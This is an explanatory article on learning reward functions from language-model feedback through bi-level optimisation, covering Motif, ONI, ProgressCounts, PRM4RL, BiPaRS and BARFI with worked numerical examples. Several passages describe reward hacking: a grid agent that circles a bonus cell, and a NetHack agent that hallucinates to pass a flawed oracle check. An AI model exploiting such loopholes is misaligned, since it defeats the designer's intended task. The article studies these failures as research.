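# Learning reward functions from language-model outputs with bi-level optimisation

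## What is the problem, and how is it set up at two levels?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. The easiest reward to write, 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else, is often one an agent can hardly learn from. A language model can supply hints, for instance by scoring intermediate steps, and designers can turn those hints into extra rewards. Some of the hints will be wrong, and bi-level optimisation is a way to use them anyway. One process trains the agent on the current mixture of rewards, and a second adjusts the mixture according to how well the trained agent does by a standard the designer trusts.

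### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. A policy π_θ gives the probability of each action in each state, where θ are the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The expected return J(θ) measures how good the policy is.

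Many algorithms improve the policy by following the policy gradient, the derivative of J with respect to θ. In its simplest form the estimate from one episode is

```
Σ_t  G_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)
```

where G_t is the return from step t onwards. Each action the agent took becomes more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. This formula also shows why sparse rewards are hard. If the agent never reaches the goal, every G_t is 0, the whole sum is 0, and the policy stays where it was. A robot that must reach for an object, grasp it and put it down in the right place may receive nothing until it has happened to do all of this in order. Even when it succeeds once, the single reward at the end gives little indication of which earlier movements mattered.

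Designers add auxiliary rewards to the primary reward, which is the task reward they trust and can measure. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of a bonus that depends on the distance to the goal. Frequent rewards alone do not help much. As the paper points out, a reward of −1 in every state other than the goal arrives at every step but gives the agent no information about which way to go.

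An auxiliary reward can be informative and still mislead the agent. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles to collect the progress reward repeatedly (recounted in Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

### A grid with a bad hint

A small numerical example shows the same failure. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid. Entering the top right corner gives it a reward of 100 and ends the episode. The designer asks a language model which cells indicate progress. The model picks the centre, which is reasonable because a shortest route can pass through it. The designer then adds an auxiliary reward of 50 for each entry to the centre cell. The agent trains on the sum of the two rewards, called the shaped reward.

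Let the discount factor be 0.9, with no time limit on an episode. An agent that steps out of the centre and back in again collects 50 every second step. Counted from its first entry, this is worth

```
50 + 50·0.81 + 50·0.81² + …  =  50 / (1 − 0.81)  ≈  263
```

An agent that continues to the goal, four steps away, gets 50 + 100·0.9⁴, or about 116. The best policy under the shaped reward therefore circles forever and earns a primary return of 0. Such a reward is misspecified, meaning that its best policy is not optimal under the intended reward, which expresses what the designer wants.

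Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment on a grid with these two rewards, 100 at the goal and 50 for the centre. They trained REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on the plain sum of the two and report that it "learns to loop around the center state". They wrote the bonus by hand, without a language model, but the arithmetic would be the same if a language model had supplied it.

Shrinking the bonus can stop the circling, but the safe value depends on the discount factor and the distance to the goal. In the five-by-five grid, circling stops being the best policy once the bonus falls below about 15. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus has to fall below about 2, because an agent that discounts less gains more from repeating a small reward. In a large task, the designer would have to know a good deal about the solution to work out a safe value. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*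 (2024) describes the usual practice of multiplying the extra reward by a weight and lowering the weight until the bad behaviour goes away. This can also remove the benefit of the extra reward, and it doesn't guarantee in general that the best policies stay the same.

### The two-level problem

Bi-level optimisation turns that manual search into a mathematical problem. Write r_φ for the shaped reward, where φ stands for its adjustable parameters. In the grid, φ could be a single number, the weight on the language model's bonus; in larger systems it could be a weight for every state, or all the weights of a network that mixes the two rewards. Let Alg be whatever learning algorithm trains the agent. Leaving aside one extra term, the formulation of Gupta and colleagues is then

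```
upper level:   choose φ to maximise  J_p( θ*(φ) )
lower level:   θ*(φ) = Alg( r_φ )
```

Here θ*(φ) is the policy that training on r_φ produces, and J_p is the expected return counted in primary reward only.

The lower level uses states, actions and a single reward per step to train θ alone. That reward combines the task's contribution with the language model's, and the two parts are not separated. The upper level uses the primary return of the resulting policy to change φ, and it does not directly control the agent's actions. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting where the upper level cannot change the rules of the environment either, so changing φ affects the agent only by changing its reward.

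This indirect route determines the shape of the hypergradient, the derivative of the upper-level objective with respect to the reward's parameters:

```
dJ_p/dφ  =  dJ_p/dθ*  ·  dθ*/dφ
```

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient on the primary reward. The second is how the outcome of an entire training run changes when the learned reward changes slightly. Most of the technical work in the field goes into estimating this second factor with a tolerable amount of computation.

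Suppose the lower level in the grid example always finds the best policy for the shaped reward. The primary return from the starting cell is then about 48 for every weight below roughly 0.31, where the agent goes to the goal, and 0 for every weight above it, where the agent circles. The upper-level objective therefore jumps at that threshold and has zero slope everywhere else. Gupta and colleagues observe more generally that small changes to a reward often leave the resulting policy unchanged, so a gradient method has no slope to follow unless the problem is smoothed first. At the threshold, circling and going to the goal are equally good under the shaped reward but very different under the primary one, so the formulation has to specify which of the tied policies counts. Zeng and colleagues choose the most random of the best policies and prove that it is unique under their assumptions.

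A learner with unlimited time and memory doesn't need the bonus. With a weight of 0, it trains on the trusted primary reward alone, which is already as good as any other reward, and still gets a primary return of 48. Real learners stop early, so the bonus can help them. In the grid, an agent with a weight of 0 learns nothing until it happens to reach the far corner. A small positive weight gets it to the centre, halfway there, and leaves the goal worth reaching. The two-level problem is therefore useful only because θ*(φ) is what a limited algorithm achieves. Ignoring the auxiliary reward can still be formally optimal, so Gupta and colleagues add a term that favours rewards that give prompt feedback.

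### What stands at the upper level

J_p is one of several possible standards, and Zeng and colleagues state the problem with a general function f in its place. The upper level chooses the reward parameters to minimise f, which may depend on those parameters and on the best policy they induce. Their examples include reward shaping and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which developers train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The language model's role depends on what the designer can use as f, and the cases fall into three groups.

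**A measurable primary reward.** When the designer has a game score, a goal cell or a pass/fail test for a program, the language model's output is only an auxiliary signal. If its hint leads the agent to go in circles, the primary return drops, which pushes the upper level to reduce the hint's weight. This protects only what the primary reward measures. If the designer also wants the agent not to knock things over on its way to the corner, but the primary reward is just 100 points for getting there, the upper level will not add the missing requirement.

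For many tasks nobody can write down a trustworthy score, but a judge can compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. The upper-level standard is then agreement with these preferences, and the reward has to be learned, with no primary reward alongside it. When people make the comparisons, a language model can still help. A language model can also be the judge, in which case its preferences become the standard. Bahrpeyma cites Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues, 2022), in which AI feedback based on a written list of principles supplies the preferences for training.

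When the designer has **only a written description of the task**, the judge of whether behaviour fits it is often a language model, or a vision-language model that compares camera images with the text. The same model may both propose the reward and grade the result. Suppose it misreads the description of the grid and takes the centre to be the destination. The circling agent then scores well at both the lower and upper levels, and no step of the optimisation detects the mistake.

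This grouping is based on what is used to judge the new reward. Bahrpeyma instead sorts methods by whether the new reward is added to the task reward or replaces it. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward as program code, counts as replacement in that scheme. But Eureka chooses among the candidate programs by measured task performance, so for the question of trust it belongs with the methods that have a primary reward.

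The most important distinction for safety is between the first group and the other two. When there is a task reward, researchers can ask whether an added term changes the best policy, and for some forms of auxiliary reward, above all potential-based shaping, there is a proof that it does not. Bahrpeyma argues that they cannot ask this when the reward is itself a model of somebody's preferences. They can then ask only the statistical question of whether the learned reward stays accurate about a target that nobody observes as the agent's behaviour drifts away from the examples used to fit the reward. This seems right, and it means that good results with a measurable primary reward are weak evidence about systems that lack one.

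### Where the idea came from

The two-level view predates modern language models. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) traces it to the optimal-rewards framework that Satinder Singh and colleagues proposed in 2010. That framework separates the reward that defines the task from the reward the agent learns from. The best reward for learning is the one that leads a given agent in a given environment to the highest task reward. It can differ from the task reward because every real agent has limited computation, memory and data, and a different reward can make up for some of those limits. The original work found such rewards by searching exhaustively through a space of candidates, which does not scale.

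In the same year, Sorg, Lewis and Singh replaced the search with gradient ascent. They treated the reward as a parameter of a planning program that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and improved it by differentiating the planner's output with respect to that parameter. Guo and colleagues extended this to Atari games with image inputs in 2016. Their method also learned only the reward, and still used a planner that needed a model of the game.

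Zheng and colleagues extended the approach to agents that learn their own policies. Their algorithm updates the policy once on the sum of the task reward and a learned "intrinsic" reward, which a network outputs for each state and action. It then differentiates through that update to find how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have altered the new policy, and combines this with the policy gradient on the task reward alone. This would normally take two episodes per round, one before the update and one after, but they reuse the first episode and reweight its actions to correct for the change in policy.

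The 2018 experiments covered 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, and several simulated robots. The method beat the same learner without the intrinsic reward on most tasks. The Atari results are the best from a search over settings, including six values of the intrinsic reward's weight, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. The intrinsic reward was a randomly initialised network trained using the game score, so there was no language model and no outside hint to correct. Gupta and colleagues later objected that methods of this type look only one or a few updates ahead, which is a poor guide to where training will end up.

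Later work widened both levels. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) optimises the reward for an agent's return over its whole lifetime, across tasks drawn from a distribution, so that knowledge captured in the reward can carry over to later lifetimes. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) lists an early link to language among the successors of the optimal-rewards work. In 2020, Colas and colleagues learned reward functions conditioned on verbal descriptions of what an exploring agent had done. Two further methods, BiPaRS (Hu and colleagues, 2020) and BARFI (Gupta and colleagues, 2023), add a hand-written auxiliary reward, and the upper level determines how much of it to use. A language model's output can replace the hand-written reward in the formula once there is a way to turn text into a number for each step.

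## How does a language model's output become a reward?

A reinforcement learner needs a numerical reward at every step, sometimes for billions of steps. A language model returns text, is far too slow to answer at every step of such a long run, and often cannot read the raw state of a game or a robot. Designers work around these limits by asking the model for one of four things: a score for a single state, a choice between two states, a program that computes the reward, or a program that only estimates progress. Each of the four tends to produce a different kind of error.

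### Scores for single states

The most direct method is to describe the current state in words, ask the model for a number and give the agent that number as its reward. Separate answers aren't guaranteed to use the same scale, so a model may give one event a 7 and then a better one a 6. Asking only whether an event is helpful avoids this problem but loses detail. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in NetHack, a dungeon game that often displays short messages such as "You kill the newt!". The researchers showed Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, one message at a time, together with the goal and four worked examples. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each message the model calls helpful and 0 for any other, so finding a few gold coins brings the same reward as finding a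 rare artefact if the model calls both helpful.

Another variant converts the descriptions of the state and the goal into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and uses their similarity as the reward, so the model doesn't need to write an answer. This reward can reflect the topic of a goal but miss what the agent is supposed to do. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues tested a simple version, built from the vectors of individual words, on the opposite goals of collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. Agents trained on the two goals behaved almost identically. When the reward came from the language model's helpful/unhelpful labels instead, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

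### Preferences: how Motif works

Choosing the better of two events is often easier than scoring one alone. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) built a reward for NetHack entirely from such comparisons.

To get events to compare, they first trained an ordinary agent on the game score for a billion steps, saved episodes at regular intervals, and repeated this with ten random seeds. They drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million saved observations. The game's messages, which appear on 10% to 20% of screens, served as captions.

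The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 then received the two captions of each pair, with instructions to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. It wrote background on NetHack and an analysis of both captions, then answered "1", "2" or "none". It did not receive the map or the agent's actions.

To get from choices to numbers, the method trains a small network r that assigns a reward to each message. The Bradley–Terry model links these rewards to the choices by giving the probability that the judge picks the first observation:

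```
P  =  exp r(o₁) / ( exp r(o₁) + exp r(o₂) )
```

If the network gives the two messages rewards of 2 and 1, then P is about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of the following loss over all pairs:

```
answer "1":      −log P
answer "2":      −log (1 − P)
answer "none":   −½ log P  −  ½ log (1 − P)
```

With P at 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the language model chose the first message and 1.31 if it chose the second. If it answered "none", the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal. Once trained, the network can score any message almost instantly, including messages the language model was never given, so training the agent needs no further calls to the language model.

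P depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every message would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, but it would pay the agent simply for staying alive. The preferences therefore cannot determine which events deserve a positive reward, and the designers have to decide that. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues rescale the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, set everything below the median to zero, and divide the rest by N³, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. The agent then trains on

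```
0.1 · (processed message reward)  +  c · (task reward)
```

with c = 0.1 when the task is to maximise the game score and c = 10 for tasks with sparse rewards.

The median threshold removes some noise from doubtful judgements, but it also removes penalties. A message about kicking the player's kitten is among the lowest-ranked, yet it gets a reward of 0, the same as an uninformative message. Dividing by N³ matters more, and makes a message's second appearance worth an eighth of its first and its third worth a twenty-seventh. In the five-by-five grid with the misplaced bonus, this rule would cut the reward for the second visit to the centre from 50 to 6.25, so an agent at the centre would do better to go on to the goal. Without the counts, the NetHack agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that its set of actions did not support.

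The language model's judgements were imperfect too. The researchers noticed a general bias towards longer messages. In one answer they present as an example of good judgement, Llama 2 ranks a message about "a staircase up" above one about solid stone on the grounds that the staircase may lead deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads the other way. The verdict may still be right, but the training data records only the verdict and not the mistaken reasoning behind it.

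### What Motif achieved, and the hallucinated oracle

An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on the sum of the two scored higher still. Three other tasks gave a reward of 50 for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward alone never reached the third or fourth level, nor did agents given a standard novelty bonus, while agents using Motif made substantial progress. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, agents using Motif learned faster, but those with the novelty bonus eventually did better.

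The game score had already influenced Motif's reward in the first result, because the captions came from agents trained on that score and the prompt listed ways to raise it. The language model therefore had not fully replaced the task reward. When the researchers removed the scoring hints from the prompt, the agent still played well, though less well than before.

One task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, Motif succeeded about 30% of the time, while earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stood peacefully beside another monster until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle, and the software counted the task as complete.

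Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce unwanted behaviour when combined. Their evidence suggests a simpler explanation. The success check accepted anything that looked like the oracle, so the task reward was misspecified from the start. The agent trained on that reward alone did not exploit the flaw, but it also achieved nothing else on the task, so its behaviour is no evidence that the reward was sound. With Motif's reward added, the agent could survive thousands of turns and win fights, which let it reach a loophole that the weaker agent never found.

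Two further experiments fit this reading. When the researchers changed the check so that success no longer counted during hallucination, Motif still solved the task, but less often. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. So the combination does matter, because it determines which solution the agent finds. But an upper level that measured primary return would have missed the problem, because it would have counted each hallucinated oracle as a success and given the language model's reward more weight.

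### ONI: labelling during training

Motif needs a varied collection of captions before training starts, and collecting them usually requires an agent that can already make some progress. ONI, a system by Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, removes the need to collect captions in advance. While the agent plays, a separate server runs the language model and labels captions from the agent's experience, newest first. Neither process waits for the other. Over two billion steps (19 to 20 hours), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labelled about 810,000 captions, or roughly 0.04% of the observations. The game simulation ran at 80% to 95% of its original speed.

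The researchers compared three ways to use the labels. ONI-retrieval stores each caption with its helpful/unhelpful label in a table and gives a reward of 0 to any caption not yet in it. ONI-classification trains a network to predict the label, including for new captions. ONI-ranking collects pairwise preferences from the language model and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, as Motif does, but updates that model throughout training.

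Averaged over five runs, ONI-classification matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, but did worse on the oracle task. It did not need the extra billion steps that Motif uses to collect its captions. With no task reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. Compared with ONI-classification, ONI-retrieval did slightly worse and ONI-ranking was not significantly better. With only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse, while classification still performed well.

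Two of their results are reasons not to give the language model too much credit. The word-vector reward, which involves no language model, came close to Motif and ONI on these tasks. The same reward without the episode counts failed completely on the tasks where they tried it. For simple goals early in the game, a rough measure of which messages are relevant may be enough if the reward for repetition shrinks quickly. The language model's understanding matters more when the goal excludes something, as in "X but not Y".

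The size of the language model also seems to matter less than it once did. In 2023, Motif's success on the third-level task rose steadily as Llama 2 went from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. A year later, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues reran Motif with the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the game score or the oracle task.

### Reward code and progress estimates

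In a robot simulator, the state already consists of numbers such as positions, angles and speeds. A designer can give the language model the names of these variables and a description of the task, and ask for a program that computes the reward from the variables. Eureka and Text2Reward generate the whole reward this way. Running the program at every step takes almost no compute. However, the language model has to choose a weight for each term and estimate the range of each variable, and it often does this badly.

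ProgressCounts asks for less. Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, gave GPT-4-Turbo a one-sentence task description, the simulator's variables and three helper functions for distances and rotations. The model writes a function that returns one or more measures of progress, and indicates for each whether it should go up or down. For turning a cup with two hands, one could track the grip on the handles and another the cup's orientation. Ordinary code then divides the range of progress into 1,000 bins and counts the visits to each. The agent receives

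```
task reward  +  0.001 · 1/√(visits to the current bin)
```

The second term rewards the agent for reaching levels of progress it has rarely seen. It doesn't depend on the size of the progress value, so an error in scale does less damage than if the value itself were the reward.

The researchers tested this on the 20 two-handed tasks of the Bi-DexHands benchmark. The average success rate was 0.59, which they report as 13% above rewards written by human experts and 4% above Eureka. They trained with four candidate functions per task, while Eureka used 80. Success varied widely across tasks, from at or near 1.00 on some, such as opening scissors, to at or near 0 on five others. Using the same progress values directly as the reward gave 0.45, and counting visits to states grouped by a general-purpose hash, without the language model, gave 0.34. Both figures come from single runs, while the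 0.59 is an average over five.

Without the helper functions, GPT-4-Turbo included the object's speed in its measure of progress for a catching task, although speed was not directly relevant, and success fell from 0.76 to 0. When the model wrote the bins itself for the cup task, its ranges were wrong and success fell from 0.97 to 0.

The most recent of these methods, PRM4RL, uses changes in progress instead of counts. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to split a task into subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and to write a function Φ that gives overall progress in any state. Finished subtasks count 1 each and the current one counts as a fraction. The reward is

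```
γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)  +  bonus on success
```

The reward uses potential-based shaping, with the language model's progress estimate as the potential. The policy earns a reward for moving forward and loses about as much for moving back. It also receives an embedding of the current subtask's name.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks from MetaWorld and five from ManiSkill, both simulators of robot arms. They compared it with Text2Reward, with the simulators' expert-written rewards, and with their own version of ELLM, an earlier method that rewards an agent for following a language model's suggested goals. PRM4RL did best on nearly all of the tasks. On two of the harder ones, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while every baseline succeeded less than 15% of the time. They did not compare PRM4RL with ProgressCounts,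 and the two papers share no benchmark, so the results don't show which method is better.

When the researchers used the progress value itself as the reward at every step, success rose at first and then fell, even though the agent's total reward kept growing. Their paper includes a sample of GPT-4o's code for a pick-and-place task that would produce this pattern. Progress climbs towards 3 as the object nears its goal, but the last branch of the code sets it to 1 when the task succeeds. An agent rewarded this way gets more by holding the object just short of the goal than by finishing. The sample also computes the arm's "initial" distance to the object from the arm's current position, so measured progress stays at 0 while the arm approaches an object that hasn't moved. The potential-based form removes the incentive to hover, but with this code it would still give the agent a penalty of about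 2 at the moment of success, so the bonus must exceed that penalty for finishing to be rewarded in the short run.

### Which form works best?

In the broadest comparison, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (October 2024), Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of language-model reward, with no task reward, in web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld. Llama 3 judged text and PaliGemma, a vision-language model, judged images. Preferences were the only form that worked in all four settings. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack. Embeddings did worst overall. How well reward code worked depended heavily on whether the environment supplied readable variables, and it could match preferences when the model also had enough information about how the environment worked.

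Preferences may work well partly because the judge favours progress towards the goal before the agent reaches it. In a small grid with a key and a locked door, the learned reward was high when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door, well before it reached the goal. The agent then only had to learn which actions led to the next of these events.

This does not settle which form of answer is best for tasks that also have a primary reward. When ONI added the language model's reward to a primary reward in NetHack, helpful/unhelpful labels did as well as preferences. ONI's prompt contained worked examples, and its rewards shrank with repetition, so the details of the prompt and of the processing may matter as much as the form of the answer. Preferences also fail when the model giving them does not understand the scene. On a MetaWorld task in which the arm sweeps an object into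 a hole, they led to only 15% success until Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on captioned images of the task. About 100 images were enough for a large improvement.

### Who sets the weight?

In all four systems described in detail here, the designers fixed the balance between the language model's reward and the task reward before training.

| Method | Weight on language-model reward | Weight on task reward | How the designers set it |
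|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.1 | 0.1 for game score, 10 for sparse tasks | By hand, by type of task |
| ONI | Labels: 0.1 for game score, 0.4 or 0.5 for sparse tasks; ranking: 0.05 | 0.1 for game score, 10 for sparse tasks | By hand, by type of task and variant |
| ProgressCounts | 0.001 | 1 | By hand, once for the whole benchmark |
| PRM4RL | 1 | A constant success bonus | By a fixed formula |

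The weights on the language model's reward and the task reward affect results. Motif did best on the game score when the two weights were about equal, and lost its advantage as the weight on the task reward grew. ONI's two label-based variants needed a larger weight on the language model's reward for sparse tasks than for the game score. For ProgressCounts, cutting the weight from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered success on a catching task from 0.76 to 0.40 but made little difference on two other tasks.

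ProgressCounts comes closest to having an upper level, because Sarukkai and colleagues train a policy with each of the four progress functions and keep the function whose policy has the highest task success. This chooses between complete rewards but does not adjust the weight. ONI changes its reward during training, but only to fit new labels from the language model. The language model never labels the same caption twice, so a wrong label stays in the data for the whole run, however much it lowers the agent's score.

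## How does the upper level decide how far to trust the auxiliary reward?

The upper level sets the auxiliary reward's weight by calculating whether a slightly larger or smaller weight would have produced a better agent. With only two actions, this calculation is short enough to do by hand. BiPaRS and BARFI approximate it for larger problems.

### Two actions and a wrong score

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions. The right action earns a primary reward of 1 and the wrong action earns 0. A language model mistakenly scores the right action 0 and the wrong action 2. The shaped reward is the primary reward plus w times the score, so the right action is worth 1 for any w and the wrong action is worth 2w.

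The agent uses a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.5, which means that it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(shaped reward / 0.5). A learner arrives at this policy if it maximises the shaped reward plus 0.5 times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The probability of the right action is

```
p(w)  =  exp(1/0.5) / ( exp(1/0.5) + exp(2w/0.5) )  =  1 / ( 1 + exp(4w − 2) )
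```

Since only the right action earns primary reward, p is also the expected primary return. The hypergradient is the derivative of this return with respect to w, −4p(1 − p).

| Weight w | Shaped reward, right action | Shaped reward, wrong action | Probability of right action | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.42 |
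| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.98 | −0.07 |

At a weight of 1, where the two rewards are simply added, the agent picks the right action only 12% of the time. The hypergradient is negative, so the upper level lowers the weight. If each update adds the hypergradient to the weight, the first two updates lower the weight to 0.58 and then −0.39, and the probability of the right action rises to 42% and then 97%.

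A weight of 0 ignores the language model and gives 0.88. A negative weight does better still, because the score is consistently wrong here and its opposite is therefore reliable. A weight of −0.5 widens the gap between the two shaped rewards from 1 to 2. The hypergradient is still negative at that point, so the weight would keep falling, more and more slowly, unless the designer penalised large weights.

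Reversing the score works only if the language model makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose the agent meets a second situation equally often, and there the language model correctly scores the right action 2 and the wrong action 0. The best single weight for both situations is 0, which puts the agent back at 0.88. With a weight of −0.5 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, it reaches 0.98 in both. A weight that depends on the state can therefore make use of a language model that is right only half the time, provided that something in the state indicates when the model is right.

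The calculation also depends on the agent being somewhat random. With a temperature of 0.1, an agent trained at a weight of 1 picks the right action about once in 22,000 tries, and the hypergradient shrinks to −0.0009. When the agent is both wrong and nearly certain, the upper level gets almost no gradient for adjusting the weight.

### BiPaRS: a weight for every state and action

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, extended the single weight to a function z_φ that can take a different value, positive or negative, for every state and action. They called the method BiPaRS, short for bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping. Its shaped reward is

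```
primary(s, a)  +  z_φ(s, a) · auxiliary(s, a)
```

For the upper level, Hu and colleagues prove a version of the policy-gradient theorem in which the derivative is with respect to φ:

```
∇_φ J_p  =  E[ ∇_φ log π_θ(s, a) · Q_p(s, a) ]
```

Q_p(s, a) is the expected primary return after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Like an ordinary policy gradient, the formula raises the probability of actions with high primary value, but it can do so only by changing φ. The term ∇_φ log π_θ, which measures how φ affects the policy, is hard to compute. In the two-action problem, a formula gave this effect directly. A neural network's policy results from a long series of updates, so Hu and colleagues offer three ways to approximate how it depends on φ.

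Explicit mapping, the paper's least computationally demanding approximation, gives the policy network the current weights as an extra input. The software can then differentiate the network's output with respect to those weights, and the weights with respect to φ. The computation grows only with m, the number of parameters in z_φ. However, this derivative measures how the existing network's output changes when it is given different weights, which may differ from how training on a different reward would have changed the network.

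Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update instead. Suppose the lower level has just made one update from a batch of samples, where g_i is the gradient of log π_θ for sample i and α is the learning rate. If the old parameters θ count as fixed, the new parameters θ′ depend on φ only through the rewards in that batch:

```
∇_φ θ′  ≈  α Σ_i  g_i · Σ_t  γ^t · auxiliary_t · ∇_φ z_φ(s_t, a_t)
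```

The inner sum runs over the steps that followed sample i. The upper level then collects new episodes with the updated policy and measures their primary return. If making the action in sample i more likely would increase the primary return, the method raises the weights on the positive auxiliary rewards that came after it. If it would reduce the return, the method lowers those weights. The order of multiplication greatly affects how much memory this needs. With 10,000 policy parameters and 1,000 weight-function parameters, a poor order requires a table of 10 million derivatives for each sample, while a better one requires storing only about 11,000 numbers.

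The old parameters also depend on earlier values of φ, because earlier weights shaped earlier updates. Incremental meta-gradient learning keeps a running estimate of that dependence and carries it forward:

```
∇_φ θ′  =  ( I + α Σ_i Q̃_i · ∇_θ g_i ) · ∇_φ θ   +   α Σ_i g_i · ∇_φ Q̃_i
```

Here Q̃_i is the value of sample i under the shaped reward. This covers the whole history of training, but it involves a matrix of second derivatives. Hu and colleagues estimate that the computation for each sample grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters. They suggest approximating the matrix, using a small policy, or leaving the second-derivative term out.

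### Helpful, harmful and random hints

Most of the tests used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The primary reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. The lower level used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each test lasted 1.2 million steps, with 20 runs per method, and all weights started at 1.

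The helpful auxiliary reward gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the pole's tilt. With discrete actions, PPO alone kept the pole up for about 170 steps, and every method that used the auxiliary reward got close to 200. Simply adding the auxiliary reward was one of those methods, so the upper level wasn't necessary here. With continuous actions, all the methods performed similarly. The average weights rose to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and 1.8 with the incremental version.

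In the harmful test, the agent lost 0.1 whenever the tilt became smaller. Agents trained on the unweighted sum of the task and auxiliary rewards performed poorly throughout. Under BiPaRS, the weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. With continuous actions, both meta-gradient versions came close to the score of about 180 steps that PPO reached without the auxiliary reward, while explicit mapping reached only 130. With discrete actions, the meta-gradient versions beat PPO's earlier score. Hu and colleagues then kept the learned weights and trained new policies from scratch with the same harmful reward. These agents learned faster and ended up better than PPO alone, so the weights contained information about the auxiliary reward itself that was useful beyond the original training run.

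Another test used auxiliary rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1. BiPaRS did better than simply adding these to the original reward, and its explicit-mapping version reached about 170 steps with continuous actions. With discrete actions, however, all three versions stopped at 150 steps, while PPO reached 170 with no auxiliary reward. The upper level reduced the damage from a useless auxiliary reward but did not remove it, and with discrete actions the designer would have done better to leave that reward out.

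In the purely helpful and purely harmful tests with continuous actions, the method with a single learned weight learned better and faster than all the others, including BiPaRS. The full weight function did better only when Hu and colleagues made the hint helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left. This agrees with the two-action problem, where separate weights are worth having if the errors differ between states and otherwise only add parameters to learn.

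The last tests used five simulated robots and an auxiliary reward that penalised strong forces at the joints. The penalty conflicts with moving well, so the aim was to see whether the upper level would stop following it. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, both meta-gradient versions did far better than the other methods. They first reduced the forces and later increased them. Hu and colleagues caution that their scores may fall short of the best published results on these robots because the auxiliary reward makes the tasks harder.

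### BARFI: a learned reward and a learned discount

BiPaRS can multiply the auxiliary reward but can't create a reward where there was none. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues introduced a more flexible form in BARFI, short for "behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization":

```
r_φ(s, a)  =  f(s, a)  +  a_φ(s) · primary(s, a)  +  b_φ(s) · auxiliary(s, a)
```

The upper level learns f, a_φ and b_φ. The b_φ term serves the same purpose as BiPaRS's weight but depends only on the state. The f term is a separate learned reward, so it can encourage a useful step that the task and auxiliary rewards both leave out. Without the auxiliary reward, f becomes a learned intrinsic reward of the kind that Zheng and colleagues trained on Atari in 2018. In the small experiments, all three are linear functions of state features. In the largest experiment, f and b_φ are single numbers and a_φ stays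 at 1.

BARFI also learns the discount factor that the lower level uses. The upper level maximises

```
J_p( θ*(φ, γ_φ) )  −  λ · γ_φ
```

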